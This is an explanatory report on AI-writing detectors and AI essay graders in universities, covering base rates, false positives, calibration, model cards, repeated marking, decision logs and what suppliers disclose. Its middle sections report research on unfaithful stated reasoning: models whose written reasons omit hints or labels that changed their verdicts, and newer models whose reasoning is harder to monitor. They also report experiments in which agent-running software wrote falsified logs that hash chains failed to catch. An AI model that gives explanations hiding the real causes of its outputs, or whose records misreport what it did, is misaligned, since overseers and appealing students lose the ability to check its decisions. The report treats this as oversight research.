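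In this example, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a catch rate of 80 per cent checks 10,000 essays. (The invented card gives 85, but 80 keeps the numbers round.) If 10 per cent of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 800 of those 1,000 and 90 of the 9,000 student-written ones, so 90 per cent of its flags are right. If only 2 per cent are AI-written, the same detector flags 160 of 200 and 98 of 9,800, so only 62 per cent of its flags are right and more than a third of the students it flags wrote their own essays.

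If *p* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The supplier can measure *c* and *f* on test essays, but not *p*, which depends on how many students at this university used AI for this assignment. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of AI-written essays and 95 per cent of human-written ones. When half of all essays are AI-written, 95 per cent of the essays it flags are AI-written, but when 1 per cent of all essays are, that share falls to about 16 per cent.

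Half of the invented supplier's 10,000 test texts were AI-written, a common proportion in test sets. The detector flagged 4,300 texts, 4,250 of them correctly. The supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that 99 per cent of its flags were correct, but the share would be much lower at a university with few AI-written essays. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the paper that proposed model cards, recommends listing the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. Readers can use that figure only if the card also gives the proportion of AI-written texts in the test.

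Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, describe a hypothetical early-warning system that predicts which of 1,000 students will fail a physics exam. Its predictions are correct for 93 per cent of the students, yet only 30 of the 80 it warns go on to fail. Since 950 of the 1,000 pass, a system that never warned anyone would be 95 per cent accurate.

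### Whether a university can find the base rate

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, argue that detector scores can't serve as evidence because nobody knows the base rate, the share of papers that are AI-written. For a detector that flags 90 per cent of AI-written papers and 1 per cent of human-written ones, they calculate that 47.6 per cent of flags are right if the base rate is 1 per cent, 90.9 per cent if it is 10 per cent, and 97.5 per cent if it is 30 per cent. Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the offence must be more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues conclude that a score can't meet this standard without a known base rate. A working group at Mount Royal University in Canada used their calculation in the university's *Advisory* (2026), which recommends that staff avoid detectors.

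A university can tell whether most flags are right without knowing the exact base rate, the share of essays that are AI-written. It only needs to know whether the base rate is above *f*/(*f* + *c*), where *f* is the detector's false positive rate and *c* is the share of AI-written essays it catches. At that base rate, right and wrong flags are equally common. For a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a catch rate of 80 per cent, this is a base rate of 1.2 per cent. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026) cites a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 from the detector company Pangram's audits of its own product. If that rate held locally, with the same catch rate, most flags would be right even if only one essay in 5,000 were AI-written.

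Some base rates are also high. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran a commercial detector on applications to an American master's programme that banned AI. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56 per cent of applicants.

A university can estimate its base rate, *p*, from its own flags. If *q* is the share of essays flagged, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate, then *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*). The invented university's termly report listed 640 flags on 20,000 essays, so *q* is 3.2 per cent. The table uses the model card's catch rate of 85 per cent and tries three values for the false positive rate among the university's own students.

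| False positive rate at the university | Estimated base rate | Flags that are right, out of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 445 (70%) |
| 2% | 1.4% | 246 (38%) |
| 3% | 0.2% | 41 (6%) |

The same 640 flags could be mostly right or almost all wrong, depending on whether the supplier's 1 per cent false positive rate holds for these students. The estimate therefore depends on how accurately the university knows its own rate, which it can measure.

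Even a reliable figure of 62 per cent would be a poor reason to find every flagged student guilty, because 98 of the 258 would be innocent. It is also unclear which group's base rate to use. Isley and colleagues' detector flagged 69.3 per cent of international applicants and 38.6 per cent of domestic ones. A panel that applied those figures to individuals would be treating a student's nationality as evidence of cheating.

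### Testing the detector on the university's own essays

Isley and colleagues measured the false positive rate locally by running two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any flag was almost certainly wrong. The researchers compared several settings and kept the two that wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of applicants on average. They couldn't measure the catch rate this way, because nobody knows which of the later essays were AI-written.

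Bassett and colleagues object that students may write differently now, partly because they read so much AI-generated text. The worry is fair, and supervised essays written this year would address it. Old essays are still better evidence of the error rate in a history department than the supplier's test set.

The test should also report error rates for separate groups of students, because an average can hide a large difference. Suppose second-language writers submit a tenth of the 10,000 essays, 2 per cent of essays in every group are AI-written, and the detector catches 80 per cent of those. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest second-language essays but 1 per cent of honest essays overall, second-language writers receive 49 of the 98 wrong flags. Only 16 of the 65 flags in their group, or 25 per cent, would be right. A panel that relied on the model card's average error rate would assume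 62 per cent.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, shows why better engineering may not remove such gaps. The argument rests on total variation distance, a measure of how different two sources of text are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if no text could come from both. A detector that sees only the text can't flag two sources at rates that differ by more than this distance. If a group's writing is at a distance of 0.75 from AI output, a detector that catches 80 per cent of AI texts must also flag at least 5 per cent of the group's honest essays. Garland hasn't measured these distances for real students, so the result is more useful for explaining a gap than for predicting one. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false positive rates from under 1 per cent to nearly 100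 per cent for different detectors on the same human-written academic texts.

Garland recommends that universities collect essays they know to be human-written and group them by first language, degree, year and type of task. They would then report each group's false positive rate beside the share of AI texts detected for the same task. Garland would also set thresholds by group. Varying the threshold by assignment seems easy to defend, but varying it by students' first language could itself be discriminatory.

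A false positive rate measured on a small number of texts is uncertain. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives when it tested two detectors on 200 human texts, but a detector with a true rate of 1.5 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) set one detector's threshold to give a 5 per cent false positive rate on 40 human-written articles, or two articles. The true rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

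### What the percentages count

Two model cards can both report a 1 per cent error rate when one counts whole documents and the other counts single sentences. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* gives both rates for Turnitin, a company whose detector many universities use: below 1 per cent for documents and about 4 per cent for sentences. A student's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once also grows with each submission. At 1 per cent per essay, an honest student who submits 24 essays over a degree has a 21 per cent chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose style resembles AI output will keep that style. Fewer students would therefore be flagged, but some would be flagged several times.

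A detector's error rate also depends on which verdicts count as a flag. Some detectors return "mixed" for texts they classify as part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted "mixed" as a miss in its tests on fully AI-written passages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) counted it as AI when comparing two detectors. Isley and colleagues found that counting "mixed" and less confident verdicts as flags raised one detector's false positive rate per essay roughly tenfold.

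A published error rate depends on what the supplier counted as "AI-written" when it labelled its test texts. Schnell points out that a student might use AI for an outline, a first draft or only the grammar, and that a detector can perform very well on a definition that has little to do with the university's rule. A flag that is correct by the supplier's definition may therefore concern a student who did nothing forbidden.

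### Moving the threshold

Suppose the university raises its threshold until the false positive rate falls to 0.2 per cent and the catch rate to 50 per cent. At a base rate of 2 per cent, the detector now flags 100 of the 200 AI-written essays and about 20 of the 9,800 honest ones. About 84 per cent of flags are right, up from 62 per cent, and the number of wrongly flagged essays drops from 98 to about 20, but the detector misses half of the AI-written essays. Turnitin accepts this kind of trade-off. Its vice-president of AI told Times Higher Education that missing some AI-written text is part of the design (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, 2026).

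*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that institutions choose a "policy cap", such as the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, and compare detectors at that cap. The university then decides how much harm is acceptable instead of relying on a default setting. A cap of 0.5 per cent would allow at most about 100 wrong flags on 20,000 essays. It would not limit the share of flags that are wrong, because that still depends on the base rate.

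The early-warning system in Kieser and colleagues' example missed 20 of the 50 students who failed. If a warning leads only to an offer of extra teaching, a school may prefer a lower threshold that misses fewer students but produces more unnecessary offers.

### When a score of 0.87 means 87 per cent

Even a well-calibrated detector's scores are accurate only for a particular mix of human and AI texts. The second column of the table shows perfect calibration on a test set in which half the texts are AI-written. The other columns show how the same scores hold up when a smaller share of the texts is AI-written, assuming the human and AI texts are otherwise like those in the test.

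| Score | AI-written share in the test set | At a base rate of 10% | At a base rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.87 | 87% | 43% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 68% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 67% |

For a score *s* from such a test set, the corrected probability is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)). At a base rate *p* of 2 per cent, the history student's 0.87 means a 12 per cent chance that a machine wrote the essay. This is far below the 62 per cent for flags in general, because most flagged essays score well above 0.87 and this one only just crossed the threshold. Kieser and colleagues also distinguish the average reliability of a system's warnings from the uncertainty about one student.

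The correction works only if the test set and the university differ in base rates alone. If honest history essays tend to score higher than those in the supplier's test set, correcting the scores requires local data. The score also may not be a probability. Turnitin's percentage, for instance, estimates how much of the document is AI-written, so 87 per cent on its report would not mean an 87 per cent chance that the student used AI.

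### What a card can document about the decision boundary

If a rule is simple, its supplier can document the decision boundary exactly. Suppose an early-warning system uses two marks out of 100, one for physics knowledge (*k*) and one for problem-solving method (*m*), and warns a teacher whenever 0.6*k* + 0.4*m* is below 50. Anyone can check the result by hand. A student with 40 for knowledge and 60 for method scores 48, so the system warns the teacher. With 65 for method, the student would have scored 50 and the system would not have sent a warning.

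Nothing comparable exists for a large neural network that classifies essays. Replacing any one of the history student's 1,812 words with another from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 90 million different essays, and replacing two can produce about four quadrillion. The supplier could publish the network's internal numbers, which completely determine the boundary, but a reader would still have to run the network to find out which side an essay falls on. In practice, a model card can report only results from samples, such as error rates for short essays, translated essays or essays that students corrected with grammar software.

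When a language model marks essays, its output depends on the prompt (the written instructions it receives) and on settings such as how much randomness it uses in choosing words. An instruction to "mark strictly" can move the line between a pass and a fail. With randomness switched on, that line becomes a range within which the same essay might pass on one run and fail on the next. The company that built the model can't document where the line falls if a school or another supplier wrote the prompt.

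### A new model under an old name

Mitchell and colleagues recommend a new model card with every release, because a card for one version can mislead users of another. Their example is a program that scores how toxic online comments are. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better.

Detectors change in the same way. The newspaper study used version 2 of Pangram, and Isley and colleagues used version 3.1 in their checks, so neither result necessarily applies to the version a university buys today. Suppliers also change how they report results. On 8 July 2024 Turnitin began showing an asterisk instead of any score below 20 per cent, according to *Turnitin*, a University of Melbourne staff guide. A university that compared average scores before and after that date could mistake the new display for a change in its students'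 behaviour.

If an update raised the invented detector's false positive rate from 1 to 2 per cent, wrong flags on the 10,000 essays would double to 196, and the share of flags that were correct would fall from 62 to 45 per cent. A model card can also go out of date while the detector stays the same, because students switch to newer language models whose text it may catch less often.

### The fields a usable card needs

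Mitchell and colleagues already asked for many of the entries below, including versions, thresholds, confidence intervals and results by group. They also suggested that digital cards include a slider showing the error rates at each threshold. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) adds to the list an explanation of how developers keep a model accurate after release, something cards seldom include.

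| Field | Why a school needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date and changes since the last version | To match the card to the version in the decision log |
| What counted as AI-written, and which language models produced the test texts | To compare the supplier's definition with the school's rules |
| What counts as a flag, and whether rates are per sentence, essay or student | To avoid combining rates that measure different things |
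| False positive and catch rates at several thresholds, including the default | To supply *f* and *c* for the threshold the school uses |
| The number of texts behind each rate, with a confidence interval | To see how far a rate could be from the truth |
| The same rates by student group, type of task and length | To use the rates that fit the student and the assignment |
| The share of AI-written texts in the test set, and the source and age of the human ones | To correct the scores for a different base rate |
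| A calibration table, or a statement that the score is not a probability | To interpret a score such as 0.87 |
| For a language model, the full prompt and settings | To reproduce a mark or a flag |
| Permission and instructions for testing the system on the school's own essays | To check *f* locally |

The accuracy of the supplier's figures still depends on its honesty, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, which makes the last field especially valuable. The school has to supply the base rate, and a range is safer than a single guess. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a catch rate of 80 per cent, about 45 per cent of flags are correct if the base rate is 1 per cent, and about 90 per cent are correct if it is 10 per cent.

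## Experiments on logged reasons, repeated runs and the people who read the records

The misconduct panel's calculations depend on the log entry having been true when the detector's server wrote it. A university can't easily test this on real cases, because it doesn't know which entries are false. Researchers can instead make software write false entries and see which checks catch them. They have also run experiments on the reasons language models write beside their answers, on repeated marking, and on people who read AI output. Much of this work comes from outside education.

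### Logs kept inside and outside the software

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied AI agents that run commands and edit files. The program that runs an agent also writes the record of what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to one such program's log and made the program write a false record in 28 runs. In 14 runs the log left out something the model had produced, and in the other 14 it included something the model had not. The hash chain verified every time. A separate process kept a second log outside the program, and comparing the two logs in both directions exposed all 28 false records.

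Zhao cites this result alongside the proof that integrity does not establish completeness. The hash chain was bound to fail, but it was less obvious how well comparison with an outside log would work on records the investigators had never seen. In a later test, the comparison detected 109 of 115 altered records in five formats. In another, the researchers fixed every comparison rule before the runs, and the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

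Reaching zero false alarms took work. In the test on 115 records, the rules chosen beforehand would have wrongly flagged 37 of the unaltered originals. That number fell to 1 only after the researchers read the records and added exceptions for harmless differences. A university that compares its detector's log with its submission portal's log can expect similar false alarms at first.

Logs were also missing entries when nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, omitted some of the model's requested actions from its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the program rejected a reply from the model, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Everything in those records was true, and they looked complete. A detector that rejected a student's first upload and scored the second could leave the same kind of gap. None of the sixteen agent programs that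 Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program itself.

The agents worked on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results don't show how often a commercial detector or grading system omits events. The method also assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. The researchers could check this for 84 of their runs because the model provider kept its own copies of all 708 calls, which matched the outside log exactly.

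Two logs can also contain the same false information. In one test, the program wrote a false result in its log and gave the same result to the model, so the outside record of their messages contained it too. A separate record of how each process had ended exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred. Similarly, if a portal sent the detector another student's file, both systems could log the same wrong fingerprint. Checking it against the student's own copy of the essay would reveal the mistake.

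### Whether the logged reason produced the mark

A language model that marks essays can write a short reason for each mark, and an appeals committee may well treat that reason as the cause of the mark. Researchers test whether stated reasons reflect actual causes by adding a detail to the prompt that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they know the detail was one cause and can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

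In 2025, tests of this kind found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned an influential hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the working text that models produce before answering, but in only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. A grading product that logged only the final explanation could therefore lose most of the acknowledgements. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

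In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models a task closer to marking, which was to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. Each text carried an irrelevant label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and the researchers then swapped the labels. On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the date. Labelling the writers "educated" or "uneducated" moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points, and its reasons mentioned the label 13 per cent of the time. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect. These are older models, the test used 100 pairs from each of two datasets, and none of the texts was student work. Brief reasons also leave a model little room to list every influence, although comments beside marks are usually brief too.

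*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that AI feedback on the same student essays changed with the description of the student. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received less constructive criticism and more praise. An investigator could find this only by resubmitting an essay with a different description of the student, and would know to do this only if the log included the student details in the prompt.

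An AI grader's scores for grammar, vocabulary and other criteria may not be fully separate judgements. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 small language models as they scored answers from a Taiwanese English test. For each criterion, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished good answers from deliberately worsened ones, then measured how the score changed when they pushed the activity along that direction. If a model judged grammar separately, pushing along the grammar direction should have changed the score of an essay with bad grammar more than pushing along the vocabulary direction did. The difference was only about 2 per cent of the effect. An entry reading "grammar 3, vocabulary 5" could therefore reflect a single overall impression. The models had not been trained to follow instructions and the largest had about 10 billion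 parameters, so a commercial grading system might behave differently.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. If *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *b* their accuracy with it, then:

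gain = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent is a gain of 20 per cent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Models' own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones. However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

These findings are compatible with the hint experiments, because explanations can be informative on average and still omit the deciding factor in a particular case, such as one under appeal. A committee can treat the logged reason as a hypothesis and test it. If the reason given for a low mark is a missing counter-argument, someone can add one, rescore the essay several times and see whether the mark rises.

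The tests of stated reasoning all predate the newest models, whose reasoning may be less informative. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Google DeepMind likewise described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it said the reasoning was still legible and informative. These findings are hard for outsiders to replicate because they rest mainly on the developers' private tests. A university that relies on logged reasoning in appeals could find that reasoning less useful after its supplier's next upgrade.

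### Scoring the same essay again

If a student disputes an AI mark, the obvious check is to score the essay again. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 12 models and 2,377 essays. These included 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national examination, marked out of 1,000. Each model scored each of the 977 at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

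When the same model scored the same Brazilian essay repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 43 points, slightly more than one step on one of the examination's five criteria. The study measures consistency as the share of variation that comes from differences between essays and not from repetition:

φ(*k*) = *E* / (*E* + *R*/*k*)

*E* is the variance between essays, *R* is the variance between repeated scores, and *k* is the number of scores averaged. In the study overall, *E* was 14,552 and *R* was 1,877, which gives a consistency of 0.89 for one score and 0.96 for the average of three. Nine of the twelve models reached 0.80 with a single score, and the other three reached it with the average of two.

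A high reliability figure can conceal changes that matter to individual students. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), the most stable model had a reliability of 0.992, yet its repeated runs agreed exactly on only about 72 per cent of scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, over five runs on a chemistry dataset, one model changed 2.9 per cent of its verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Every change involved an answer to which the model gave a probability close to one half. Results for students near a pass mark would be unstable in the same way, and these students have the most reason to appeal.

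Part of the variation comes from the model's randomness setting, known as temperature. Sunkavalli used 0.7, a common value, and estimated that this setting produced 38 to 100 per cent of the variation between runs, depending on the model. A university could ask its supplier to set the temperature to zero, which would make a mark easier to reproduce but no more accurate.

A model can mark consistently and still be inaccurate, for example by always being too harsh. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient of the twelve models averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below. All twelve had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a supplier that published only a correlation would hide this difference. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all the essays passed when marked by humans but failed when marked by one of the cheaper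 models. Adjusting that model's scores using 100 human-marked essays reduced this share to 10 per cent, but another 16 per cent of the essays then passed although humans had failed them.

Repeating the marking does not remove such a bias. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports on handwritten university exams that an AI system marked in two sessions a week apart. Its totals correlated at 0.97 with the human totals but averaged about two-thirds of a mark higher in both sessions.

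Human markers vary too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners gave the same answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. They disagreed about how much it mattered that the candidate applied a legal provision without citing its number. Three AI models gave scores in between. One answer doesn't establish how often examiners disagree this much. On the American essays in Sunkavalli's study, two trained markers differed in average harshness by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the AI models differed by 15 to 33 per cent.

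### When the version or the prompt changes

Sunkavalli also compared successive versions of models on the same Brazilian essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its average score could fall by 133 points even though the pupils' writing had not changed. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of these five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, would need about 100 essays.

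The version number in a log would let the school explain the fall, but might not let anyone reproduce an old mark. During the study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's. Researchers sometimes fail to record the version. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the software requested the "latest" version of a model and did not log which version it received. A separate check of 2,250 requests on the same day found only one version, but a school that discovered the same gap in its log a year later could not run that check.

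The log also needs to include the full prompt. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested 171 combinations of models and settings on a computer science exam that 570 students had taken and two humans had marked. The best combination had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two humans differed by an average of 2.61 marks. When the researchers added a short instruction to act as a strict grader, 14 of 17 open-weight models had average errors of at least 8 marks, and three of those stopped grading. A log entry that included the model's name and version but not that instruction would not explain the marks.

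Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting platform, so the shifts may come partly from changes in how the platform ran them. Suppliers now sell newer models, which could shift more or less. The essay collections had no information about the writers' backgrounds, so the study can't show whether a new version would treat some groups of students worse than others.

### How people use scores, explanations and logs

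Kieser and colleagues recommend that a teacher look more closely at a student when an early-warning system is uncertain about its prediction. This assumes that people respond sensibly to the uncertainty a system reports. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice. One group saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, another an explanation of its verdict, and the rest no explanation. The three groups were about equally confident in their decisions and reported similar reliance on the AI. People were slightly more confident when the system's certainty was high, averaging about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, against 5.6 when it was low. If panel members react the same way, a score of 0.87 could make them more confident even if the detector is badly calibrated.

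*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recorded people's decisions in three stages: unaided, after seeing an AI prediction, and after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy beyond the prediction alone. Each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that conflicted with the person's own answer. This suggests that a lecturer who has never handled a misconduct case may defer to a detector more readily than an experienced colleague.

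*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that explanations could improve performance under certain conditions, particularly among novices, but warned of over-reliance. Novices may also be the least able to recognise a wrong explanation.

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) randomly assigned students on an introductory computing course either to receive extra information about the AI system that graded their work (81 students) or not to receive it (74 students). All then answered a survey about the experience. This design can measure whether the information changes how students feel about an AI grader, but not whether it helps them notice a wrong mark.

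In the experiment most like a panel reading a log, Dai and colleagues showed volunteers a mix of original and altered records. Three people read each record, and by majority verdict they identified 37 per cent of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the originals. The AI reader that was best at telling altered records from originals identified 49 per cent of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations to make them hard to spot, so cruder tampering might be easier to detect. In a separate test of diagnosis, however, five volunteers read a record for each of 14 tasks, and the majority correctly named the underlying fault in 11. A misconduct panel might therefore work out from a log how a case unfolded but be unable to tell whether anyone had changed the log.

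Giving AI readers the outside log as well hardly changed how often they named the fault. The researchers used software to compare the two logs entry by entry, and didn't ask the AI readers to look for alterations using both. A university would be wise to run the same software comparison before a hearing. The AI readers also overestimated, by between 18 and 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words. This is a reason for caution if a university asks a language model to summarise a log for a panel.

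None of these experiments gave model cards to the people making decisions, or asked a misconduct panel to judge a flagged essay. A university could do both in a trial using essays it knows students wrote themselves. It would give every panel the same case files, give half the panels the detector's error rate and an estimated base rate as well, and count how often panels in each group found an innocent student guilty.

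## Studies of what suppliers put in their documentation

A university that ran such a trial would need to give the panels an error rate, which its supplier may never have published. To find out what suppliers publish, researchers list the items that good documentation should contain, collect each supplier's public documents and award points for the items they find. This doesn't require the suppliers' cooperation, and anyone can repeat it.

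The scores measure what suppliers publish, which may not be true. If the invented detector's supplier publishes a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it earns the same points whether the real rate is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. A supplier that tests carefully but shows the results only to paying universities earns no points for them.

### Suppliers to schools

Quay-de la Vallee, Badurak and Thakur (2025), in *Opening the Book*, examined public information from more than 100 education technology companies for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. They looked for eight elements:

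- the product's intended uses and their limits
- the AI models it runs on
- training data and methods
- how the company adapted the model for education
- testing and evaluation
- data governance, meaning how the company manages and protects data
- governance structures, such as advisory boards and ethics policies
- how easily a reader can find and understand all this

Each element was worth up to two points, and the average company scored 4 out of 16, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* gives average scores of 1.2 for intended uses, 0.7 for ease of access, 0.28 for testing and 0.26 for governance structures. If the reviewers awarded only whole points, at least 72 per cent of companies scored zero for testing. Nearly half of the average company's points came from intended uses and ease of access, which Quay-de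 la Vallee told the outlet overlap with marketing.

Quay-de la Vallee offered two explanations for the low scores. Companies may have technical information, such as test results, but see little reason to publish it, or they may not have done the work, in which case "there's nothing to say". The scores can't show which explanation is right, but a school can find out about its own supplier by asking for the test report before signing a contract. Requiring suppliers to publish would help if they have run tests, but if they haven't, regulators would also need to require testing.

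Researchers analysed the websites of 20 generative AI tools for teachers, which they had found through education blogs, and published the results in the journal AI & Society. *Hard to find, harder to understand*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that 18 of the tools named the models they ran on. Only four explained anything about how generative AI produces its content, and none described training data or procedures. Seven gave clear warnings about possible weaknesses. The others gave no warning or put it in their terms and conditions.

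Many of these tools run on another company's model, so their suppliers may not know what data it was trained on. They could still measure how often their own tool makes mistakes. Sunkavalli found that marks can shift sharply from one version of a model to the next, so naming the model helps only if the supplier also gives the version.

Disclosure of models was poorer among the ten US curriculum and technology companies in EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a scan of public materials by an organisation that reviews teaching materials. None of the companies that made tutoring and writing tools clearly named the underlying model on its own site. Product pages often implied that a company had built its own AI, but its privacy policy or technical documents sometimes showed that it licensed a model. Three of the ten gave concrete detail about data privacy, such as what data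 they collected and who they shared it with.

EdReports also found that companies often cite research on an older product as evidence for the AI feature they have added to it. A mathematics programme may have good evidence from before it had an AI tutor, but that evidence can't show whether the tutor helps. Only one company cited an outside evaluation of how its AI tool affected student outcomes. Several pointed to their membership of industry alliances, which publish principles for responsible AI but don't evaluate individual products. Nearly every company claimed that teachers trusted or loved its product, but the public materials seldom showed how it had measured this.

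EdReports chose the ten companies to cover different sizes and types of business, so its counts can't be read as rates for the whole market, and it did not test any products. Schools have lost one source of outside judgement. Common Sense Media had rated more than 2,800 education products for learning potential, but it paused those reviews in January 2026 to concentrate on the risks of AI products.

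Suppliers can also assess themselves. Experts from supplier members of 1EdTech, a standards body, wrote its *Generative AI Data Rubric*, a data privacy self-assessment for suppliers to complete. A supplier can draw on internal information that an outside reviewer never sees. But because suppliers' representatives wrote the questions as well as the answers, a school should ask for the documents behind any favourable result.

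### What developers put in model cards

Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards at a conference in January 2019 and compared them to the datasheets that come with electronic components. They proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They listed people affected by a model among the card's readers, and said these people might use it "to pursue remedies". A student appealing against a detector's flag would be such a reader if the supplier let the student see the card.

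"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, includes two sample cards. One describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. It gives error rates by age and gender at a threshold of 0.5, and shows that a much larger share of the program's "smiling" labels were wrong for older men than for other groups. The other card, for a program that scores comments for toxicity, warns against using it to judge specific individuals. It describes the training data as proprietary, which the proposal allowed because Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal private training techniques. They also doubted that cards could soon be standardised strictly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

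In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined how developers had used model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the platform hosted 74,970 models. About 43 per cent had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used an automated keyword search to identify which sections of the cards developers had filled in.

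| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually explained how they had trained a model, but even among the most popular models, fewer than half of the cards had a section evaluating how well the model worked. Evaluation sections tended to give overall results without breaking them down by group.

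Of the 639 model card sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to have been written automatically by the software that built the model. A detector's supplier could similarly have its test software write the error rates into the card at each release.

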